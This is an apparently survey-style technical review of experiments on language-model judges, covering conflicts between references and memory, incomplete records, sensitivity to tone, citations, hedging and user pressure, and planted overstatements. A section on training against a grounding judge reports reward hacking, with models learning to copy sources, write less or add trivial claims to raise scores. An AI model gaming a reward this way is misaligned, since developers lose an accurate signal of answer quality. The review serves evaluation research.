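Irrelevant text did less damage than wrong text. Mixing the right passages with ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors found from 92% to 87%. Having the judge restate the source before judging did not help, and on summaries of long documents it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

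### When a system acts on the judge's reports

Some systems send the judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the answer and have it revise. A false complaint can then turn a good answer into a bad one, as well as lower its score. Kumar and colleagues tested this on following instructions with checkable constraints, answering questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They scored the revisions without a language-model judge, so a judge's own errors could not count as improvements. The table gives the percentage of constraints met or answers correct, with Gemini as the judge giving feedback.

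| | Instructions | Questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Reports from a judge without the source material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Reports from a judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Accurate report from a checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The large loss on instructions came from wrong complaints. When the model revised its responses using reports from the judge without the source material, it fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. With no report, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the model broke the rest while making other edits. The share of constraints met kept falling with more rounds. On a subset of 300 responses, it fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

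However, few deployed judges would lack the instructions, as this one did. In a follow-up test, the judge had the user's request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put the constraints in a separate system prompt. Acting on the judge's reports still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points.

The question-answering test is closest to checking a claim against a source, because the judge had the question and lacked only the supporting text. The evidence for harm is weaker here, since the 3.7-point fall was about the same as the 3.0-point fall when the model revised without a report. The contrast was clearer with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, whose reports lowered scores by 7.3 points without the source and raised them by 15.7 with it. Gemini's reports raised scores by only 1.3 points with the source, which could be chance. Adding the source to a revision loop therefore doesn't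 guarantee better answers, because improvement depends on how precise the judge's complaints are.

### A reference that conflicts with memory

The Mowgli example, in which GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the reference, comes from a much larger experiment by Lee and colleagues. They took questions from four datasets and paired each original reference with a false replacement. In a "random swap", the replacement was another answer of the same type, such as a different person's name. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 supplied a believable wrong answer. They generated a sentence to match each reference and had 13 judges mark both sentences against both references. A sentence should pass if it matches the reference in the prompt, even if that reference is false.

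Let $\text{ACC}^o$ be a judge's accuracy with the original references and $\text{ACC}^s$ its accuracy with the swapped ones. Lee and colleagues define the accuracy gap as

$$\text{RPAG} = \text{ACC}^o - \text{ACC}^s$$

The reference-polarity accuracy gap is near zero for a judge that follows the reference. It is 100 points for a judge that answers purely from perfect memory, because that judge gets every verdict right with the original references and every verdict wrong with the swapped ones.

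On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's went only from 97.6% to 95.3%. (The paper's own breakdown by pairing implies about 97% for GPT-4o with the original references, which makes little difference to the gap.)

An accuracy near 50% does not show which way a judge errs. Separating the two kinds of error changes the picture considerably:

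| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Rejected an answer that matched the reference | Passed an answer that did not match it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% | 35% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 81.7% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking version | 7.3% | 76.0% | 58% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 5.6% | 25.4% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% | 95% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers that matched the reference but were false, and most that were true but did not match it. It behaved roughly as if an answer had to meet both conditions. That is a serious fault in a judge, but it is different from passing unsupported claims. The thinking version of Qwen-3-4B, which reasons at length before answering, behaved as if either condition was enough, so it passed most answers that were true but did not match the reference. This is the same mistake as passing the Liverpool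 claim about George Harrison. The thinking and ordinary versions of this model have almost the same accuracy but nearly opposite faults.

Most of GPT-5's remaining errors were also like the Liverpool example. It passed 8.2% of the answers that did not match the swapped reference. Some of those passes may be ordinary error, because it also passed 4.8% of non-matching answers when given the original references.

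Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not fix the problem, but their evidence is about model size. On the same SciQ test, the gap grew from 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 to 49 points at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. Other kinds of progress reduced the gap substantially. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 14 points, against 49 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points across all datasets and both kinds of swap. The GPT-4o version in the study is from August 2024 and the GPT-5 version from August 2025. So a larger model is not necessarily a more faithful judge, but the paper is not evidence that capable models cannot follow a reference.

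Prompting helped less. Telling GPT-4o to judge only by the reference reduced its SciQ gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Having it reason step by step narrowed the gap for plausible swaps from 22.0 to 17.8 points but widened it for random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which this reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model had used its own knowledge to override the reference.

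Other patterns in the data also suggest that the judges relied on memory. The gap was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. However, random swaps can produce absurd references, such as "126" as the number of University of California campuses. A judge might treat such a reference as a data error, which is sensible in many settings even though it breaks the rules of this test. The smaller gaps for plausible swaps are probably a better guide to how a judge will treat a believable source that disagrees with its memory.

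### Scoring text that the judge may think is false

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to checking a source in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They had nine models turn short structured facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some facts were true, some involved invented people or places, and some were counterfactual, such as a date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, which took place in 1620. Judges then scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts supplied, so a sentence that dates the battle to 2013 should get a 5.

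To test whether judges marked down sentences they thought were false, the researchers separately had two judges label 540 sentences as factual, fictional or counterfactual. Kimi K3 scored the sentences it labelled counterfactual 0.33 points lower than those it labelled factual. Human scores for the same two groups differed by more, 0.57 points, so Kimi was not especially harsh. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores differed by 0.10 points between its two groups, which could be due to chance, and the human scores differed by 0.05.

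Truth still had some influence on Kimi's scores, which were 0.35 points higher than the human scores on sentences about true facts and 0.16 points higher on counterfactual ones. The choice of judge also affected the study's main finding about the models that wrote the sentences. The penalty for counterfactual facts was 0.05 points using Kimi's scores and 0.18 using DeepSeek's. The researchers trusted Kimi's figure because its scores agreed better with the human ones.

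These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. The facts were deliberately local and obscure, and the judges often could not tell which were true. Kimi, for example, labelled 44% of the factual sentences counterfactual. A judge with no firm memory of a fact has little basis for overriding the source. Lee and colleagues also found smaller gaps where the model's knowledge was likely to be weak.

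### Trusting a record that leaves something out

A judge can also follow a supplied text too closely. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet standards, which newer documents regularly replace. Each faulty answer cited a replaced standard as current. The judge had the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, minus any sentence announcing the replacement, so it had to infer the replacement from what the documents covered.

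In some runs the prompt also contained a line from a record of which standards had replaced which. The researchers deleted 24 of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed the old standard in each of those cases as "in force". They counted a faulty answer as caught only if the judge gave replacement as its reason. The table shows how many of the 24 faulty answers each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
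|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Gemini caught 23 answers without the record but only 1 with it, although the two documents were in the prompt both times. All four judges caught fewer answers when the record was added, and they passed nearly all of the ones they missed without comment. The drop also appeared when the researchers deleted a second random half of the record, although that test shared 12 of its 24 items with the first test.

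This is the opposite of the error with the swapped references, where the judge was supposed to follow the supplied text but relied on its memory instead. Here it accepted the supplied line despite having evidence against it. In the terms used for the Harrison example, the judge accepted a claim because one part of its input endorsed it, without checking that against the rest, and did not bring in an outside fact.

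Doing so was somewhat reasonable, because nothing in the basic prompt suggested that the record might be incomplete, and with an intact record the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers. The record also prevented false alarms. When a newer standard had updated an older one without replacing it, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 answers when given only the documents and none when also given the record.

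The wording "no replacement recorded" was true, but the judges still made far fewer catches with it than from the documents alone, so a true statement was enough to mislead them. Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but not for Gemma. Claude's recovery was not statistically significant, as it had fewer catches to regain.

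The false alarms also came back with the warning. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of the 48 answers about standards that had only been updated, and Gemini flagged 6, the same number as each had flagged from the documents alone. The record was right about all of these standards. The judges seem to have stopped relying on the record and gone back to the documents, but it would have been better to weigh the two against each other for each answer.

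A judge that silently passes a faulty answer may still have noticed the conflict. Shah and colleagues later added an option to report that the record and the documents disagreed. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faulty answers, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini had therefore passed many answers despite a conflict that it could report when the format allowed. It is still unclear why the other judges passed faulty answers. They may have trusted the record, or given too much weight to a short explicit line and too little to evidence that required inference.

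It would be tidy if some models trusted supplied text too much and others too little, but one model appears in both experiments and did both. In the swapped-reference test on SciQ, Qwen 2.5 32B rejected 77% of the answers that matched the reference. In a pilot for the standards test, it caught 22 of 24 faulty answers from the documents and only 9 with the incomplete record. (It was not checking the documents well to begin with, since it also flagged 43 of 48 old citations that were correct for their date. Its verdicts nonetheless moved with the record.)

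The difference may be due to memory, since a model is likely to have memorized school science better than the status of a particular technical standard. But the tasks also differed in wording and layout, and no experiment here varied memory while holding those fixed. A developer who wants to know how a judge will handle conflicting text would have to test it both with a source that contradicts well-known facts and with a record that omits obscure ones.

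## Experiments that change how a claim is worded but not what supports it

Researchers test whether a judge responds to style by keeping the content of an answer fixed, adding a feature that should not matter, and counting how many verdicts change. The usual features are a confident tone, a fake citation, needless detail, extra length and agreement with the user.

A confident tone mostly leaves the facts unchanged, but a fake citation or an invented figure adds a claim that the source does not support. Tests that treat such additions as irrelevant therefore suit judges of general quality better than judges of grounding. Removing a hedge can also change whether the source supports a claim, and edits that do so belong in the same category as planted errors.

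### Adding a feature to the worse answer

Zhou and colleagues built the JudgeBiasBench test set around their distinction between judgment error and judgment bias. They started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For style features, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing or weakening it in the better one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped any pair where it disagreed with the original human choice. Of the 500 pairs sampled for each feature, 351 remained for assertive tone and 295 for sycophancy. Two annotators checked 100 of the remaining pairs from the style tests and found that the feature was present in 95 and that the better answer was still better in 97.

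A judge may pick the wrong answer before anyone rewrites anything. To keep such errors out of the measure, Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were right at first:

$$\text{bias sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the rewrite and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the rewrite}}$$

The table gives this rate, in percent, for nine of the 18 judges. The sycophancy column covers answers that agree with or flatter the user.

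| Judge | Assertive tone | Citation or authority | Concrete detail | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 11.9 |
| o4-mini | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7 | 12.9 | 12.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3 | 28.2 | 45.5 | 39.7 |
| Auto-J 13B | 45.5 | 42.4 | 75.1 | 50.3 |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4 | 62.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 |
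| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 6.3 | 3.6 | 7.9 | 13.7 |

Auto-J and Prometheus, two models trained specifically to judge, did much worse than the general-purpose models. But Skywork-Reward-V2, a small reward model, did about as well as Claude on tone and citations, which Zhou and colleagues credit to its large, well-filtered training data. Accuracy on the original pairs was a poor predictor of sensitivity to these features. Another 8-billion-parameter reward model matched Skywork's 83% accuracy on those pairs, but its sensitivity rate across all features was 23.3%, against 11.4% for Skywork.

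The low rates in the table are harder to interpret than the high ones, because the measure counts changes in only one direction. Over all twelve features, Claude changed 384 right verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to right ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes for the worse and 118 for the better, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%. A judge that ignored style completely but reversed a tenth of its verdicts at random would still have a sensitivity rate of about 10%. (Some of the changes for the better may come from the filter, which kept only pairs that a strong judge still got right after the rewrite.)

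### Training a judge to resist the features

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias through training. They had GPT-4o write extra answers that were plausible but subtly wrong and that prominently displayed one of the style features. They first trained a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a small set of GPT-4o's verdicts and reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing the right answer.

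Training the judge with the extra answers reduced its sensitivity rate from 26.9% to 10.8%, while the same training without them reduced it only to 20.7%. On four general tests of judging, the judge trained with the extra answers agreed with the correct labels only 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points less often than the one trained without them. Adding more of the biased examples did not help further and generally made the judge worse at ordinary comparisons.

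The judge may not have learned to ignore style. After training, its accuracy was 72.1% on the original pairs and 77.4% on the pairs with features added. A judge that ignored a feature should do about equally well with and without it. The rise suggests that the judge learned to mark down answers with the feature. That improves accuracy when the feature always appears in the worse answer, as the style features did in both the training data and the test. The filter could account for some of the rise, but the untrained judge's accuracy fell by 10 points on the same pairs. Two reward models trained on such data also did better with the features than without them.

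### Adding the feature to the better answer

To distinguish a judge's indifference to a feature from dislike of it, researchers can add the feature to the better answer as well. A 2026 study did this with material from CALM, a catalogue of twelve judge biases in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In the original CALM experiments, the researchers sent the unaltered prompt twice as a control. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts when they added a fake citation, compared with 9% when they only repeated the prompt. For GPT-4 Turbo the figures were 15% and 14%, so the citation had almost no effect beyond the variation from repeating the prompt.

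Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract the second figure from the first:

$$\text{excess} = \text{share of verdicts changed by the feature} - \text{share changed by repeating the prompt}$$

A rerun of nine of the CALM tests covered seven language models from 2024 and 2026 and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Citations or padding were added to the worse answer in some prompts and to the better answer in others. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition raised or lowered the share of verdicts for the answer it was added to.

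| Judge | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 | +13 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 | +2 | −4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 | −4 | −19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 | −1 | −12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 | −2 | −11 |
| Median typed decision model | −14 | −26 | 0 | −4 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with fake citations or padding, as the early literature on judges would predict, but the 2026 judges penalized both. The median typed decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time with no citation, 81% with a citation on the worse answer, and 41% with one on the better answer. Testing citations only on the worse answer would therefore have suggested that they don't sway the newer judges, or even that they make them more accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's low rate for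 citations in JudgeBiasBench could hide the same penalty.

Whether this dislike is a fault depends on the citations. Lukassen and colleagues point out that the citations they used were invented and sometimes implausible, so the judges may have been right to distrust them. A grounding judge should flag an invented citation, but it should not also reject a supported claim next to it. A test with real citations would help settle whether the newer judges only flag invented citations or also reject the supported claims beside them.

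Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut the median typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the five language models from 2026 chose the rewritten answer 55 to 77 percentage points less often. However, the two answers in this test differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear.

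Most of the added features were more likely to reverse a verdict when the typed decision model had given it a low probability. They reversed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. These figures exclude emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which also reversed confident verdicts.

### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests how judges respond to tone, using a benchmark called EMBER. Of the tests of tone, EMBER is the closest to checking a source, because half of it gives the judge a reference answer. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions and made a confident version of each, with phrases such as "I am confident that", and a hedged version, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". The judge had to say whether the answer was correct according to the reference.

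If matching the reference counts as support, the results for answers written by GPT-4 convert to these rates:

| Judge | False alarms: plain | Confident | Hedged | Catch rate: plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
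| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |

The judges caught about as many wrong answers, or more, when the wording was confident as when it was plain. Most of them penalised hedging, and Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the correct answers when they sounded unsure. Comparing only confident answers with hedged ones would have made this penalty look like a reward for confidence, so the plain version is an essential control.

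The penalty for hedging varied considerably. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more generous to hedged answers than to plain ones. Hedging raised GPT-4o's false-alarm rate by 19 points on answers written by GPT-4, but by only about 7 on answers from another system. Some hedges were very strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could take for a refusal. Hedging barely affected human annotators' accuracy, however. Three groups marked 100 answers in the plain, confident and hedged versions, and their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%.

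The other half of EMBER asks judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer without a reference. Hedging the right answer lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3% and Llama 3 8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%. Hedging can also reverse which model a judge prefers. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger of two GPT models in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

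When a judge cannot check an answer, a hedge is some evidence that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging is still a weak signal, since 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge. A judge with a reference does not need this signal, and using it penalizes cautious writing. Hedged claims are often easier to support because they assert less.

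The penalty also appears outside factual questions. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), every model that scored job interviews gave hedged answers lower marks than confident ones, on average 2.61 against 3.28. Three debiasing methods narrowed the gap on average, but some models kept their bias or became more biased.

### Deference to people

A change of wording can also make a claim look like a person's view. Kim and Khashabi tested this with multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, each with its reasoning. In one condition, a model answered the question and then received the other model's reasoning as a follow-up from the user. In the other, it saw both answers side by side and picked the more accurate one. They aimed for the first answer to be right in about half the cases.

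On average, the models adopted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when it came as a follow-up and 43.6% when the two answers were shown side by side. The difference matters most when the first answer was right. GPT-4.1 gave up a right answer in 23.5% of cases after a rebuttal and 13.4% in a side-by-side comparison. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 80.3% and 43.4%. GPT-4o mini was instead more likely to give up a right answer in the comparison.

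When a user wrote "The answer should be C" without giving reasons, the model switched to that answer 84.5% of the time. When the researchers presented the same letter in a more formal prompt, also without reasons, the model switched only 24.1% of the time. Kim and Khashabi attribute the difference to the casual, assertive style of the user's message. But the formal prompt also included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis, which may explain much of the gap.

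Persuasion is sometimes helpful, because a model should give up a wrong answer. The researchers subtracted the share of right answers that a model abandoned from the share of wrong answers that it replaced with the challenger's. The difference was 24.6 points for side-by-side judging, 21.1 for a full rebuttal, and 17.1 for the bare assertion. The bare assertion changed the most answers but was among the least useful ways to correct a model.

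Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025), in *From Fact to Judgment*, changed only who appeared to make a claim. They asked five small models to judge a right and a wrong answer to each of 790 questions that often attract false answers. In one version, the model judged a statement such as "The correct answer to this question is that humans landed on the moon". In the other, one speaker asked the question, a second answered it, and the model judged whether the second speaker was correct.

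The table shows their results as error rates, with false answers standing in for unsupported claims. It also gives the coin-flip model's $P_+$, the share of a judge's errors that are lenient.

| Judge | False-alarm rate: statement → speaker | Catch rate: statement → speaker | $P_+$: statement → speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39.8% → 24.9% | 80.3% → 67.3% | 0.33 → 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 43.4% → 24.6% | 90.4% → 78.5% | 0.18 → 0.47 |
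| Gemma 3 12B | 26.4% → 15.6% | 75.9% → 64.4% | 0.48 → 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.7% → 74.3% | 83.5% → 85.5% | 0.19 → 0.16 |

Rabbani and colleagues call GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Gemma sycophantic and Llama 3.1 8B overcritical. The first three became more lenient when a speaker made the claim, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Balanced accuracy rose by 1 point for GPT-4o mini and 3.5 for Mistral, and barely changed for Gemma. Llama already rejected most true statements without a speaker, so adding one made it only slightly harsher.

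When the researchers told the models that a correct verdict was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in both versions. Llama 3.1 8B kept almost none of its correct verdicts on true statements. But the researchers challenged only correct verdicts, so accuracy could not have risen.

Claims about what most people think had less effect on newer language models. Lukassen and colleagues told judges that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They counted a judge as biased only when they could be confident that it changed more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance. Five of the eight typed decision models met that standard, but none of the 2026 language models did. Two of those five are built on Qwen3.8-27B. They changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 6 for Qwen3.8-27B itself. Something about turning the model into a decision model, or how it receives the question, made it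 more likely to defer to the claimed majority.

### How far the results apply when the judge has a source

Almost none of these judges were given a source. In JudgeBiasBench and CALM, they compared two answers on general quality, and in the studies of deference they relied on what they had learned in training. EMBER gave them a reference, but it was short enough to compare with the answer quickly.

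Wording may affect judges less when they have a source to check. Style mostly changes verdicts in close cases, and a source can make an uncertain case clear. Ye and colleagues also found stronger biases when the two answers were closer in quality. Confident wording should therefore seldom lead a judge to accept a claim that the source flatly contradicts. It should be most likely to mislead the judge when the source supports the claim only in part or in a passage that is hard to find.

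Wording can affect a judge's verdict even when the judge has the correct answer. When GPT-4o was given a reference answer, hedging increased the share of correct answers it rejected by 19 percentage points. It was more robust in comparisons without a reference, although those were a different task.

A judge that gives one verdict and receives no reply cannot defer to a rebuttal. If a user or another model can contest the verdict, Kim and Khashabi's results favour giving the judge both arguments in a new prompt instead of continuing the conversation. Given the framing results, a judge might also be more lenient when asked "Is the assistant's answer supported?" than when asked "Does the source establish this claim?", but that comparison needs testing with a source present.

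A direct test would give the judge one source and two claims, one supported and one unsupported, each in plain, confident and hedged wording. It would repeat every prompt to measure how much the judge's answers vary by chance, then run everything again without the source. The hedges would need care, since a hedge that weakens the claim itself can make an unsupported claim supported. In the Harrison example, "I think the album came out in 1970" still gives a specific date to check, while "the album may have come out in the 1960s or 1970s" is a different claim.

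### Training a model against a grounding judge

Developers also reward a model during training for answers that a grounding judge scores highly. Any feature that raises the score for the wrong reason can then become more common in the model's answers.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that models trained this way learned to copy. A sentence copied from the source is fully supported, so the judge is right to pass it, but a string of such sentences can be a poor answer. The usual defences only replaced this problem with others. Related shortcuts are writing less, since a short answer has fewer claims that can fail, and including trivially true claims. The paper addresses the trivial claims by checking each sentence against the question alone. Because these models did learn to produce supported text, copying is a different failure from learning to sound convincing.

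Leaving grounding out of the reward can reduce factual support. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model trained only to give correct answers became more correct, but its score for factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82. Its overall quality score still rose because it averaged support with correctness, relevance and consistency. Adding a reward for faithfulness to the evidence raised factual support to 4.55 with little effect on correctness. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) similarly found that rewarding only the final answer made small models' reasoning less faithful, even when the answer was right, and that rewarding faithful steps helped on questions with a supplied text. Its evaluation relied partly on language-model judges, so some of the improvement could reflect biases in their scoring.

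Two experiments on related tasks had less success. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), researchers added a reward for faithful reasoning when training models to answer questions about images. The models learned to follow helpful captions or reasoning in the prompt, but not to tell valid reasoning from invalid. The reward was for consistent reasoning rather than for support from a source. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to fit its explanations to the correct label. The explanations became well structured and plausible, but no better grounded in the moderation policy.

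There is better evidence that training can teach a model to exploit a grounding reward through copying and other shortcuts than through confident wording. A developer could test for confident wording by rewriting a model's answers from before and after training in the same plain style, without changing their claims, and scoring them again with the same judge. If the answers from after training lose much more of their score than the earlier ones, part of what the model learned was style.

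## Experiments that plant unsupported claims in supported text

A judge that is unaffected by tone can still pass claims that the source does not support. To test for this, researchers take a supported claim, make a small change meant to break the support, and check whether the judge's verdict changes. They know what each verdict should be because they planted the error. But the changed claim may still be supported, so the better studies also have people check the items.

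### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, describe a judge with two numbers. Invariance, $S$, is how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that leaves the support unchanged. Sensitivity, $R$, is how often the verdict changes after an edit that changes the support:

$$S = \Pr\big[J(x) = J(T_I x)\big], \qquad R = \Pr\big[J(x) \neq J(T_C x)\big]$$

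Here $J(x)$ is the verdict on claim $x$, $T_I$ is a harmless edit and $T_C$ is one that changes the correct verdict. In the Harrison example, $T_I$ could replace "came out in November 1968" with "was released in November 1968", and $T_C$ could replace it with "came out in 1970".

Neither $S$ nor $R$ is enough on its own to evaluate a judge. A judge that passes everything has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, and one that reverses its verdict whenever the wording changes has $R = 1$ and $S = 0$. A judge that decides every verdict by a fair coin toss scores 0.5 on both, which is a higher sensitivity than six of the seven judges in the study reached. None of these three judges uses the source. Most of the experiments on wording measured something like $S$, but $S$ and $R$ concern different edits, so a judge with $S = 1$ can have any value of $R$.

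Sensitivity differs from the catch rate because a verdict can also change in the wrong direction. If a judge either passes or flags each claim, its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate cannot exceed $R$, because every extra flag on the edited claims requires a changed verdict. A judge with $R = 0.319$ can therefore have a balanced accuracy of at most 0.66 on such pairs.

### Claims that go further than their evidence

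Chen and colleagues started with scientific sentences that matched their evidence and had a language model strengthen the claim in each with a single small edit. A model from a second family checked that the edit had not changed the facts or the style. The judges came from neither family, so no model assessed its own family's work. Three people also read every pair without knowing which sentence had been edited, and marked which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. The study kept the 246 of 288 edits for which at least two of the three picked the edited sentence. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs.

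The harmless edits changed the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. Two other kinds of edit, which lengthened the sentence, were excluded because the annotators could not agree that they were harmless. The measured invariance therefore does not cover changes in length.

A judge that flags readily will tend to have a higher $R$ and a lower $S$, so comparing judges at their default settings would be unfair. The researchers instead asked each judge for a grade and set the cut-off so that at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

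Averaged over seven judges, $S$ was 0.945 and $R$ was 0.319. The judges changed their verdict after 5.5% of the harmless edits and after 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. Llama 4 Scout did worst, with $R = 0.093$. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with $R = 0.561$ and $S = 0.917$, and still missed more than two overstatements in five. (When Haiku graded the same sentence twice, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. Most of those shifts must have been too small to cross the cut-off, or its verdicts on the harmless edits would have changed more often.)

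The edits fall into two groups. In the sentence "The method may improve performance in this basin", a *scope* edit would make the claim cover more cases, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins". A *strength* edit would keep the cases the same but state the claim more firmly, by changing "may improve" to "substantially improves".

| Edit | Group | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
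| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
| Dropping the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a standing fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |

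On average, verdicts changed after 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a difference of 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19). All seven judges changed their verdicts more often after scope edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues had predicted a difference of 33 points and had announced beforehand that they would treat anything under 10 as a refutation. The difference is probably real, but it is much smaller than they predicted and may be below their threshold.

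They had predicted that judges would miss strength edits because catching a deleted hedge requires noticing that something is absent. Their results count against that explanation. Catching a dropped condition requires the same thing, and judges noticed it more often than two of the four scope edits. Judges also missed an added "substantially", which is visible in the text, almost as often as a missing "may".

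Judges may instead treat words that express certainty as a matter of style. An early version of the study, which used a model to screen the edits, offers weak evidence of this. The model rejected all 12 valid strength edits, each time with a note that described the change but dismissed it as unimportant. If judges do the same, training them to disregard an assertive tone could make them miss more overstatements, though nobody has tested this.

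The grouping is debatable. Zhang and colleagues, whose judge checks clinical claims against quotes, also separate inflated strength from inflated scope, but they count dropping an eligibility condition as a change of scope. Moving all the dropped conditions in the table to the scope group leaves the scope average at 38% and lowers the strength average to 22%. The firmest finding is therefore a narrower one, that judges seldom react to a missing hedge or an added intensifier.

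Chen and colleagues do not regard their test as a test of support. They treat both sentences in a pair as supported and differing only in how far they reach. But the annotators confirmed that each edited sentence claims more than its evidence allows, and under the strict definition that makes it unsupported. A more serious limitation is that the paper gives the prompts for writing and checking the edits but not the prompt for the judges. It does not name its four domains either. (The abstract also reports that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to be accurate. The researchers did not run that experiment.)

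### Stronger judges and a more direct question

The best judge in that study was a small model, and the other six were also small or low-cost, so the results don't show how well frontier models do. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable judges (Qwen 3.6 Flash, GLM 5.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on the same kind of error.

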